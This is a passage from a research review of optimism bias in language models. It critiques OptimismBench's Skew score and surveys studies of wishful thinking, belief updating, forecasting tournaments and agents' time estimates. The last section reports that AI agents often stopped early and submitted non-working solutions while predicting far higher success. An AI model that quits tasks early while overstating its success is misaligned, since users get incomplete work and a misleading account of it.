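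The models answered two separate questions about each scenario. One asked for the probability of the good outcome (the student passes) and the other for the probability of the bad one (the student does not pass). The instructions told the model to answer as an outside observer, whether or not the outcome was desirable. Cho and Koshiyama asked each question 5 to 10 times and calculated a score:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

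A model that puts the chance of success at 60% and the chance of failure at 40% scores 0. If it puts failure at 50% instead, it scores +10. Cho and Koshiyama count this as optimism because a 50% chance of failure implies a 50% chance of success, and the model gave 60%.

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores, and Cho and Koshiyama call these two models pessimistic. When a scenario did state the probability, such as a graduate program's 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared.

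Each model's scores are also stable from one language to another, so each model has a consistent tendency, though not toward optimism. Across 17 models and six languages, the standard deviation was 7.2 points between models answering in the same language, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

### What the score measures

Without the brackets, the formula is:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

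The score depends only on the sum of the two probabilities, so swapping them doesn't change it. A model that gives the student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing scores +10. A model that answers 50% for passing and 60% for failing also scores +10, although it expects a worse result, and so does one that answers 55% to both questions and favors neither outcome. A model that answers 70% for passing and 30% for failing scores 0, even if only half of such students pass, which would make its answers optimistic.

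A little algebra shows that this is true in general. Suppose the true chance of success is p. An optimistic model adds t points to the good outcome and takes t points from the bad one. If it also overclaims, it adds c points to whichever outcome the question names. Its answers are then:

P(success) = p + t + c

P(failure) = 100 − p − t + c

Adding the two and subtracting 100 leaves 2c. The optimism, t, cancels out, and Skew is simply twice the overclaiming.

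Two of the paper's examples show the problem. In the abstract, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which is a Skew of −15 and counts as pessimistic. In the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, and Cho and Koshiyama call this response pessimistic because the Skew is −8.

The same problem affects Cho and Koshiyama's checks on the result. Adding a sentence of good news to the scenarios raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and adding a sentence of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative, so they concluded that the direction of the bias stays the same when the framing changes. But good news should raise the chance of success and lower the chance of failure by the same amount, leaving their total unchanged, so Skew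 would keep its sign however optimistic the model was.

Cho and Koshiyama also described the person in the scenario as "you" or as a close friend. This made a difference of less than 2 points, and they concluded that the models weren't trying to please the user. It's unclear from the paper whether those points are a change in Skew. If they are, the test could have missed flattery, because a flattering model would give a friend a higher chance of success and a lower chance of failure.

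A pilot with seven models and ten scenarios applied the formula to recommendations. The models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a Skew of −69.6, described in the paper as caution about acting. But a score that low means the two ratings added up to only about 30, so the model didn't recommend either option strongly. The pilot also compared ratings of how significant the opportunities and the risks were. All seven models had positive scores, from +16 to +42, but these ratings needn't add up to 100, since an important decision can involve both large opportunities and large risks.

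Cho and Koshiyama recognize part of the difficulty. They say that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from "joint inflation" of both probabilities rather than directional optimism, but they still list it among the most optimistic models. They also describe Skew as a measure of internal consistency and leave a comparison with people to future work. They use the same score to compare base models with their chat versions.

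### Comparing midpoints

The same answers reveal more about optimism when they are combined differently. P(success) is one estimate of the chance of success, and 100 − P(failure) is another. Their average is the midpoint:

midpoint = (P(success) + 100 − P(failure)) ÷ 2

In the algebra above, the midpoint equals p + t, so the overclaiming cancels out and the optimism remains. Nobody knows p for these scenarios, but it is the same for every model, so a model with a higher midpoint than another is more optimistic.

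The appendix to *OptimismBench* gives the average answers of six models, from which we can calculate the midpoints. (The Skews come from a smaller set of runs, so some differ slightly from the main results.)

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
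| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 20.8 points apart in Skew but only 3.5 points apart in midpoint, and all six midpoints are within about 5 points of one another. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Sonnet, the only model in the table with a "pessimistic" score, has a slightly higher midpoint than Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Cho and Koshiyama class as optimistic. Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-5.4-mini's averages as 56.7 and 56.4, which would lower its midpoint to about 50, even closer to Sonnet's.

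The paper also defines "classical optimism" as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure. None of the six models fits this definition. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the paper's definition of pessimism, though Haiku only barely.

Skew also exaggerates how much the models disagree. Cho and Koshiyama write that the answer to whether someone will keep up an exercise routine differs by 30 percentage points depending on the model. But that is the difference in Skew between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet on the health scenarios. Skew adds the gap on the question about success to the gap on the question about failure, so the models' answers differed by about 15 points on average.

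A model with a midpoint near 50 could still be biased, because the scenarios are invented and there is no record of how often they turn out well. If only 30% of people who start exercising at home keep it up, a model that estimates 50% is too optimistic by 20 points, and all six models could share that error. The paper calls Sonnet's estimates of failure "near-accurate" because they average close to 50, but there is no evidence that 50 is correct. Forecasts of real events, such as elections or stock returns, are better evidence because researchers can compare them with what happened.

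Using the midpoint also assumes that a model overclaims equally on both questions. In OptimismBench, the bad outcome is often the good one with "not" added, as in "passes" and "does not pass". If adding "not" changes how much a model overclaims, the model could look optimistic or pessimistic even if desirability has no effect on its answers.

### Overclaiming when nothing is at stake

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how models respond to "not" when neither answer is good or bad. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. For each label X, they asked models separately for the probability that the label is X and the probability that it is not X.

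The probabilities that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B stated in its answers added up to about 105% on average, as did those from Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability instead of text. This 5-point excess is about as large as Gemini 3 Flash's Skew, so overclaiming of that size can occur when there is nothing to be optimistic about.

Li and colleagues also calculated Qwen's probabilities from how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". The probabilities for X and not X then added up to only about 74%. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen was more likely to answer "no" than "yes" both when asked whether the label was X and when asked whether it was not X. The same model's probabilities for the same questions can therefore add up to more or less than 100%, depending on how researchers obtain them.

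These results also show how far wording alone can move a midpoint. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the correct average probability for a label is 33.3%. The midpoints calculated from the published averages are 31.5% for Qwen's stated probabilities, 35.3% for Jev, and 37.0% for Qwen's "yes" or "no" probabilities. These errors range from about −2 to +4 points, even though none of the labels is desirable. The 3.5-point gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet could therefore come from wording rather than optimism. A better benchmark would use "not" in half of the good outcomes, as in "the company does not lose the contract".

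Earlier models also gave inconsistent probabilities. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of uncertain claims and their negations. Each pair should add up to 100%, but GPT-4o's total was off by more than 10 points for 59% of the claims, and the small model Llama 3 8B's was for 94%. The measure treats totals of 80% and 120% alike, so it doesn't show whether the totals were too high or too low.

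It is unclear whether models overclaim more than people do, because no people have answered the OptimismBench questions. According to support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment that Li and colleagues cite, people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to about 100%, as they did in the lawyer-engineer experiment. If that also holds for the OptimismBench questions, a model with a Skew of +10 overclaims more than people do.

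Models have done better than people in direct comparisons. GPT-5's election forecasts were far more consistent than people's. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that people and 19 models attach to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely". The models' numbers came closer to adding up to 100, but this is evidence about how they understand the words rather than how they forecast events.

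### Wishful thinking with fixed odds

A more direct way to test for optimism is to keep the odds the same and change only how much someone wants the outcome. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 this way in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*. The questions were about drawing a ball from an urn, a hurricane, a football game, and a game of quidditch, the fictional sport in Harry Potter. Each question gave a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, described as coming from a computer simulation, and asked how likely the outcome was.

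The model answered without a role in some versions, while in others it imagined being in the situation or played a specific character, such as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional in Florida. When the model had a role, the outcome ranged from highly undesirable to highly desirable. An unbiased judge would repeat the stated probability every time.

The models mostly repeated the stated probability. Only two clearly raised their estimates for desirable outcomes and lowered them for undesirable ones, and only when they played a character in a sports scenario. With stated odds of 50%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the chance of a football result at 66.5% when its character badly wanted it and 40% when its character dreaded it. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33% for a quidditch result. Neither model showed the effect in the urn scenario, where the models often worked out the probability explicitly.

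Yongsatianchot and Marsella then tried to produce wishful thinking in the urn task, using more models, including some that reason before they answer. They told the models that the character felt "really hopeful", and instructed them to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide them where appropriate. The stated odds were still 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the probability of a highly desirable draw at 61.5% and of a highly undesirable one at 38.5%. Claude 3 Opus gave 65.7% and 35.5%. The effect was smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which gave 52.5% and 45%.

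Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5 also gave estimates above 50% when the hopeful character had nothing to gain or lose. They seem to have been acting out the instruction to be hopeful, and some of their answers mentioned feeling optimistic. This is evidence that a model can portray a wishful person, which matters to researchers who use models to simulate people. It doesn't show that the model would be wishful when a user asks the model for its own estimate.

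The lack of an effect in the other conditions is also limited evidence. A model that reads "the average probability is 50%" can simply repeat the figure, just as every model in OptimismBench repeated the stated acceptance rate. Optimism can affect the answer more when the model has to estimate the probability itself. However, Yongsatianchot and Marsella point out that earlier experiments found wishful thinking in people even in abstract games of chance. The models may therefore be less prone to it than people, although no people took this particular test.

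### Forecasts about people

Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, asked GPT-4 to predict how well individual people would do, without asking it to play a hopeful character. Its forecasts were too positive. The bias became smaller when they presented the same task and data as a prediction about something other than a person. Other versions of the experiment suggested that the bias came partly from GPT-4's tendency to build a positive story from the qualitative information it received.

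This is better evidence of optimism than a positive Skew. Overclaiming would raise the probability of any outcome the question named, but it wouldn't explain why the same data led to more optimistic forecasts about a person. The result also fits the Jason and Adam questions, where a description of a person influenced the models more than the base rate did. If GPT-4 reads descriptive details as signs of success and gives too little weight to how often such people succeed, base rate neglect and optimism would both raise its estimate of the person's chances.

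GPT-4's optimism differs somewhat from the human bias. The students in Buehler and colleagues' experiments were optimistic only about their own work, whereas GPT-4 was optimistic about other people. Its forecasts may reflect politeness learned in post-training or the success stories in its pretraining text, and an experiment on a single finished model can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, so the experiment needs repeating on newer ones, which would be easy because it only requires two framings of the same data.

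### A model's estimate of its own chances

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management scenarios. Its optimism test was closer to Weinstein's questionnaire. A model estimated, in multiples of 10%, how likely a good or bad situation was to happen to an unspecified person, and then to the model itself. The score was the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it was positive if the model gave itself better prospects than the other person.

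GPT-4o scored 0.14, about what a model would score if it gave a good outcome a 70% chance of happening to itself and a 60% chance of happening to someone else. That was low compared with its scores for other biases, such as 0.60 for anchoring (letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate) and 0.48 for the framing effect (judging the same fact differently when the wording changes).

This small difference is hard to interpret because a language model has no career or health of its own. It has to answer as if it were a manager or another employee, and its answers may reflect an unusually competent one. The test also has no correct answer, a weakness it shares with the questionnaires that ask people to compare themselves with others.

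A related test in the same collection does state a base rate. The model reads that an organization has hired it to supervise an activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time, then estimates its own chance of success. Malberg and colleagues treat any answer above 50% as an illusion of control, meaning an overestimate of one's influence over events. GPT-4o scored 0.15 on this test.

In some versions of the question, however, the model is also told that it knows the activity very well or will be deeply involved in it. A supervisor's experience is some evidence of success, so an answer a little above 50% can be reasonable. The versions without this detail are a cleaner test, but the published score combines them with the rest.

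### Learning from good and bad results

A forecaster can also become optimistic gradually, by learning more from good results than from bad ones. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues tested this with Claude 1.3, a 2023 model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). The model made 96 visits to imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines, and chose one machine per visit. Each machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying 50 cents, and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed all the earlier results.

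Claude never stated a probability, so Schubert and colleagues inferred its expectations from its choices. They used a standard model of learning:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

A learning rate of 0 means ignoring the result, and a rate of 1 means expecting the same result next time. The best fit had a rate of 0.87 after results better than expected and 0.10 after worse ones. If Claude expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise its expectation to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents.

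Over many plays, these rates would lead to large overestimates. A machine that wins 25% of the time pays 12.5 cents per play on average, but the model's expectation would settle around 37 cents. For a machine that wins 75% of the time, it would settle around 48 cents instead of 37.5. People showed the same imbalance less strongly in an earlier experiment with the same design, so Claude 1.3 amplified the human bias on this task.

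Two further experiments suggest that this isn't a general preference for good news. When the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. A loss on the rejected machine is evidence that Claude chose correctly, so the pattern looks more like confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. When the prompt said that someone else had played, the imbalance disappeared.

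This optimism may not be a mistake. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch to win as much as possible in these games, and the networks developed the same pattern. A player only needs to know which machine is better, and the inflated expectations of 37 and 48 cents still rank the two machines correctly. Largely ignoring an occasional loss may also help a player stay with a good machine. The same habit would be harmful in a forecast or budget, where the size of the number matters, but the experiment didn't test that.

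*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) found the opposite imbalance in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The model used intensive care patients' records to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Zeng and Zhang kept the model's previous estimate fixed and changed the new breathing measurements to show improvement or decline. Strong signs of decline raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26.

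Part of this difference arose because the risk estimates had more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the model still reacted more to bad news when the change was moderate or strong, but slightly more to good news when the change was subtle. They matched improvements and declines by the size of the change in the measurements, but a decline may be stronger evidence than an equal improvement, and then a larger response would be correct. The result shows that language models don't always learn more from good news. It doesn't contradict the casino experiment, because Qwen was judging patients and had made no choice that the evidence could confirm.

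## What do forecasting tournaments show?

By the autumn of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about public events. Their accuracy doesn't show whether their remaining errors are optimistic. The few published results that give the direction of the errors come from older models, which tended to overestimate the probability of "yes". No tournament appears to have reported whether AI systems overestimate desirable outcomes more than undesirable ones.

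### How tournaments score forecasts

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions about future events to many people or programs, waits for the answers, and scores the probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

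Lower Brier scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If such events happen 80% of the time, their average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Some questions are harder than others, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

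Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which programs compete with professional forecasters. It compares the two sides using logarithms. When the answer to a question is yes:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 66%, and it happened, the bots score about −9.5. If it didn't happen, the same formula uses the probabilities they gave to "no".

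### How accurate are the best systems?

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is like the difference between giving the correct answer a 50% chance and a 49.9% chance. The gap is tiny compared with the variation in scores between questions (p = 0.935), so the result is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which is like the difference between 50% and 41%. By spring 2026, their lead had fallen to 1.25 points.

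Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* points out that the statistical tie in the spring tournament doesn't prove that the bots and the professionals are equally good. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

The bots in these tournaments typically search the news, get several forecasts from one or more language models, and combine them. The bots vary greatly in quality. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

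AI systems have also improved in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots with about fifty questions per season. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 37th of 551, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two people. On August 20, bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with Preseen. In September, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). With only about fifty questions, luck has a large effect on who wins.

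ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had likely matched the superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will follow the market when traders overreact to news.

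*The Copier Line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore score well by repeating the price. It would also repeat any market bias, and its score would reveal little about the model's own judgment.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 and shows roughly how well models forecast before the recent gains. On the main set of 334 questions, OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 and GPT-4o had 0.188. GPT-4o mini scored 0.274, worse than answering 50% every time.

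Lu's scores don't establish whether o3 or human experts forecast better, because the experts answered only some of the questions. Lu concluded that the experts were still far ahead, but this compares their median score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's mean of 0.135 (lower is better). The experts' mean was 0.157.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the direction of the errors

Squaring an error removes its sign, so a forecast that is 30 points too high has the same squared error as one that is 30 points too low. The signed error shows the direction. If 35 of 100 questions resolve yes and the average forecast is 42%, the signed error is 42 − 35 = +7 percentage points.

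A bias of this size barely affects the Brier score. If a forecaster's signed errors average zero, adding the same amount to every forecast raises the score by the square of that amount. Adding 7 percentage points raises the score by 0.07² = 0.0049, about a tenth of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 in Lu's test. A system could therefore rank near the top of a tournament even if its forecasts were 7 points too high on average.

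A signed error of +7 can have causes other than optimism. Most questions on Metaculus resolve no, as did 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 tournament. When most answers are no, a cautious forecaster who moves every forecast halfway toward 50% will forecast too high on average. In the example above, this would raise an unbiased average of 35% to 42.5%. Someone who overclaims will also forecast too high, whether or not anyone wants the outcome in question.

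To test for optimism, we have to compare desirable outcomes with undesirable ones. Suppose half of the 100 questions ask about something people want, such as a ceasefire lasting until June, and half ask about something they don't want, such as a bank failing. Three forecasters could all have a signed error of +7 for different reasons:

| Forecaster | Error when "yes" is desirable | Error when "yes" is undesirable | Overall |
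|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward "yes" only | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Leans toward "yes" and is optimistic | +12 | +2 | +7 |
| Leans toward "yes" and is pessimistic | +2 | +12 | +7 |

The average of the two errors is the lean toward "yes", and half the difference between them is the optimism. The second forecaster leans 7 points toward "yes" and is 5 points optimistic. The midpoint in OptimismBench separates the two in the same way, but here the true outcomes are known, so the method can measure a model's actual optimism, not just compare models.

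### Do models lean toward "yes"?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but couldn't search the news. All three gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 11.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude and 14.0 for Gemini.

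Spiro divided the errors by topic rather than by desirability. The average error across the three models ranged from about +7 points for geopolitics to +25 for technology. The technology topic can include both welcome breakthroughs and dangerous accidents, and the average doesn't show which kind the models overestimated, so it isn't enough to establish optimism about progress.

Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters on Metaculus had a similar pattern of errors, including an error of +25 points on technology. Across five topics, the correlation between the human and model errors was 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

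This is weak evidence of inheritance because the people and the models were largely answering the same questions. If an unusual number of technology questions happened to resolve no, everyone's errors on them would rise together. The human figure for technology came from only 16 questions. The same problem affects Spiro's finding that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Two forecasters who answered 50% and 40% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because all the variation in their errors would come from the outcomes.

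Lu's results also suggest a lean toward "yes". The models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they rated as likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts, for example, were close to correct up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it predicted. Forecasts that are about right at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top will tend to have a positive signed error.

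Not all models may share this lean. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no". The questions tested logic, so the result may not apply to forecasts.

A tendency to say "yes" is also different from a tendency to expect change. A bot that favors "yes" would lean toward change when asked whether a minister will resign, but toward the status quo when asked whether she will still be in office in June. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave all 65 of its own bots the same prompt, which reminded them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That reminder could hide a model's own tendency to expect change, so even a signed error from these bots would reflect both the model and the prompt.

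Errors on rare events are even harder to measure. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 5%, the estimate is five times too high, but this raises the expected Brier score by only 0.04² = 0.0016. Logarithmic scoring penalizes the mistake more. On the Metaculus scale, it would lower the forecaster's score by about 2.5 points per question on average, nearly ten times the summer gap between bots and professionals. But a tournament needs hundreds of such questions to distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, and Metaculus's spring report includes neither signed errors nor separate results for rare events.

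### How leaked answers and selected questions distort the results

Spiro and Lu both ran retrospective tests, in which a model is asked to forecast events that have already happened. Such tests are quick because nobody has to wait for the answers. But a model may have read an answer in its training data, or may find it in a news search.

Leaked answers make a model look more accurate and can also change its signed error. Contrary to Spiro's argument, leakage can create a bias in one direction unless it reveals events that happened and events that didn't in the right proportions.

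If a model gives each of 100 questions a 35% chance and 35 of them resolve yes, its signed error is zero. If its training data then reveals ten of the events that happened, and it raises those ten forecasts to 100%, its average forecast becomes 41.5% and its signed error becomes +6.5 points, although its forecasts for the other 90 questions haven't changed. Leaks of this kind are plausible because news reports cover events that happened more than events that didn't.

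Spiro tried to remove leaked questions by flagging those that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% certainty, which were 27% of the questions. This filter can miss a leak that made only one model confident. Without the flagged questions, Claude's Brier score rose from 0.161 to 0.212. The human crowd's score also rose, from 0.084 to 0.100. The crowd had forecast before the answers were known, so some of the flagged questions were probably just easy.

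To check for leaks through the news, Lu collected articles for 130 questions on the day each question opened. On these, o3 scored 0.138, close to its 0.135 on the main set, where Lu had collected the articles afterward. Leaked news probably didn't affect o3's score much. Relying on a search tool's date filter is riskier. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, limited a search engine to articles published before each question was created, but it still returned some later ones, which they removed.

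Even without leaks, the news could make a model neglect longer-term patterns. In one of Karkar and Chopra's examples, a model was asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 on a certain day. Without news it correctly answered no, partly because the index tends to fall back after a rise. After reading headlines about record highs, it switched to yes. This resembles the Jason and Adam questions, where a vivid description outweighed the base rate. But the news improved accuracy in some categories, including finance, where all four models did better, so this example doesn't show how often headlines make forecasts worse.

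These results don't give a reliable signed error. The models had to answer yes or no and add a "confidence" between 0 and 1, but the meaning of that number seems to vary. In one example, a "no" with a confidence of 0.34 seems to mean a 34% chance of yes, while in another, a "no" with a confidence of 0.85 seems to mean an 85% chance of no.

The choice of questions can also hide a bias. Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and kept 392. They first dropped those with little trading, many of which were about the private lives of the people who posted them. Dropping these makes sense in a test of knowledge about world events, but it removes questions about personal hopes, where optimism may be strongest.

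Tournaments on future events, such as FutureEval, avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the outcomes yet. But they cover only selected questions, and FutureEval's are mostly about public affairs over the next few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on such questions, and argues that researchers should next find out how far this success extends to less traditional questions.

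### Do the best bots start from base rates?

Human forecasters often start with how often similar events have happened, then adjust for the details of the case. It is unclear how much bots gain from doing this explicitly. Metaculus surveyed the people who built bots for the spring 2026 tournament and compared their answers with their bots' scores in *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*. Among 41 bots, the correlation between explicitly estimating base rates and scoring well was 0.02.

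Base rates could still be useful for forecasting. A strong model may already consider them without a separate step, and the builders who added that step may have differed in other ways, such as the model they used. None of the 33 features in the survey had a statistically significant link with performance.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested different prompts in a controlled comparison and found that most barely improved forecast accuracy, though mentioning base rates helped slightly. A slight gain in accuracy could still reflect a larger change in signed error, since removing a uniform 6-point bias would improve the Brier score by only 0.0036.

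Most of the winning bots also correct the model's forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, they typically combine several forecasts, adjust them to improve calibration, and set an upper and lower limit. These steps can remove a model's lean toward "yes" or introduce new errors. A bot with a lower limit of 2% will overestimate every event with a 1% chance. Researchers would need the forecasts from before these corrections to measure the model's own bias.

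### Comparing desirable and undesirable outcomes

Cho and Koshiyama noted in July 2026 that nobody had directly measured whether optimism in models' probability judgments carries over into their forecasts. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of prediction markets, shows how researchers could measure this. It examined 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that anyone can post. In these markets, users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday.

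The final prices implied that 49.4% of these questions would resolve yes, but only 45.0% did, so the prices were 4.4 points too high. For comparable markets about outside events, they were 0.9 points too high. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences in market size, length and price, the gap between the two kinds of market shrank to 2.2 points.

Chen and colleagues found no overpricing on questions about outcomes the person didn't want, such as falling ill, though a lean toward "yes" alone would have produced it there too. On the first day of trading, other users lowered prices by 6.4 points for these unwanted outcomes and 4.5 points for outside events, but by only 0.8 points for the remaining personal questions, which also resolved yes less than half the time. The traders seem to have used something like a base rate for misfortunes and world events, but hardly to have done so for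 a stranger's goals.

Unlike the people in Buehler and colleagues' experiments, Manifold's traders were too optimistic about someone else, even when that person never traded. GPT-4's optimism about other people may therefore be closer to human judgment than those experiments suggest. The Manifold result on unwanted outcomes is tentative, though, because the keyword search used to identify those outcomes found only about half of them.

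The same analysis would work for an AI tournament. People who haven't seen the forecasts or the outcomes would label a "yes" answer to each question as desirable, undesirable or neither, and note whether it would change the status quo. Researchers would then calculate the signed error for each group, comparing questions with similar base rates so that they don't mistake the rarity of disasters for optimism.

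A single tournament season probably has too few questions to detect optimism bias. A bot with a Brier score of 0.135 has a typical error of about 37 percentage points per question (the square root of the score). To detect a 4-point difference in average error between desirable and undesirable outcomes with reasonable confidence, researchers would need roughly 700 questions of each kind. The spring 2026 tournament had about 170 yes-or-no questions, and many of them were probably about outcomes that were neither desirable nor undesirable.

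It would take far fewer questions to find out whether bots are more optimistic than people. When both answer the same question, the outcome cancels out:

(bots' forecast − outcome) − (professionals' forecast − outcome) = bots' forecast − professionals' forecast

In spring 2026, the bots and the professionals both answered 63 yes-or-no questions. If, for example, the bots' probabilities were 6 percentage points higher than the professionals' for desirable outcomes but only 1 point higher for undesirable ones, the bots would be the more optimistic group. In that sense they would amplify optimism bias relative to those professionals, even if it took several more seasons to learn how biased either group was.

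## Do models underestimate how long and how hard a task will be?

In tests from 2026, AI agents usually finished sooner than they had predicted, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy, but they also succeeded much less often than they had predicted. Both errors can occur in the same run. For example, an agent might expect to need an hour, stop after 20 minutes, and submit a solution that doesn't work. There is less evidence on projects that people carry out, and it mostly covers software tasks lasting minutes or hours.

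### How long agents expect to take

An agent is a language model running in a program that lets it work in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as agents. They asked each agent how many minutes it would take on each of 222 tasks, which ranged from science questions to rebuilding whole programs. In a separate session, the agent did the task with no time limit, while a timer outside its workspace recorded how long it took.

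| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical miss | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | about 3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |

The typical miss counts errors in both directions, while overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the last column, the average overestimate. If two tasks each take 10 minutes and an agent predicts 20 minutes for one and 5 for the other, its typical miss is a factor of 2, but its average overestimate is a factor of 1, meaning no bias. Fable's forecasts were therefore inaccurate but only slightly biased, and Sol's were strongly biased toward overestimating. The students in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, whereas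 Sol took about a third as long as it had predicted.

The comparison with students isn't quite fair, because a student has to hand in a thesis, while an agent can stop whenever it judges the task finished. The runtimes include failed runs, so a forecast that was longer than the run may have been about right for doing the job properly. An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gives this idea some support. Agents received a working program without its source code and had to write a new version that behaved the same way. Sol tended to stop after about half an hour, however complex the program was, and scored 82.0% on average. Anthropic's Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%.

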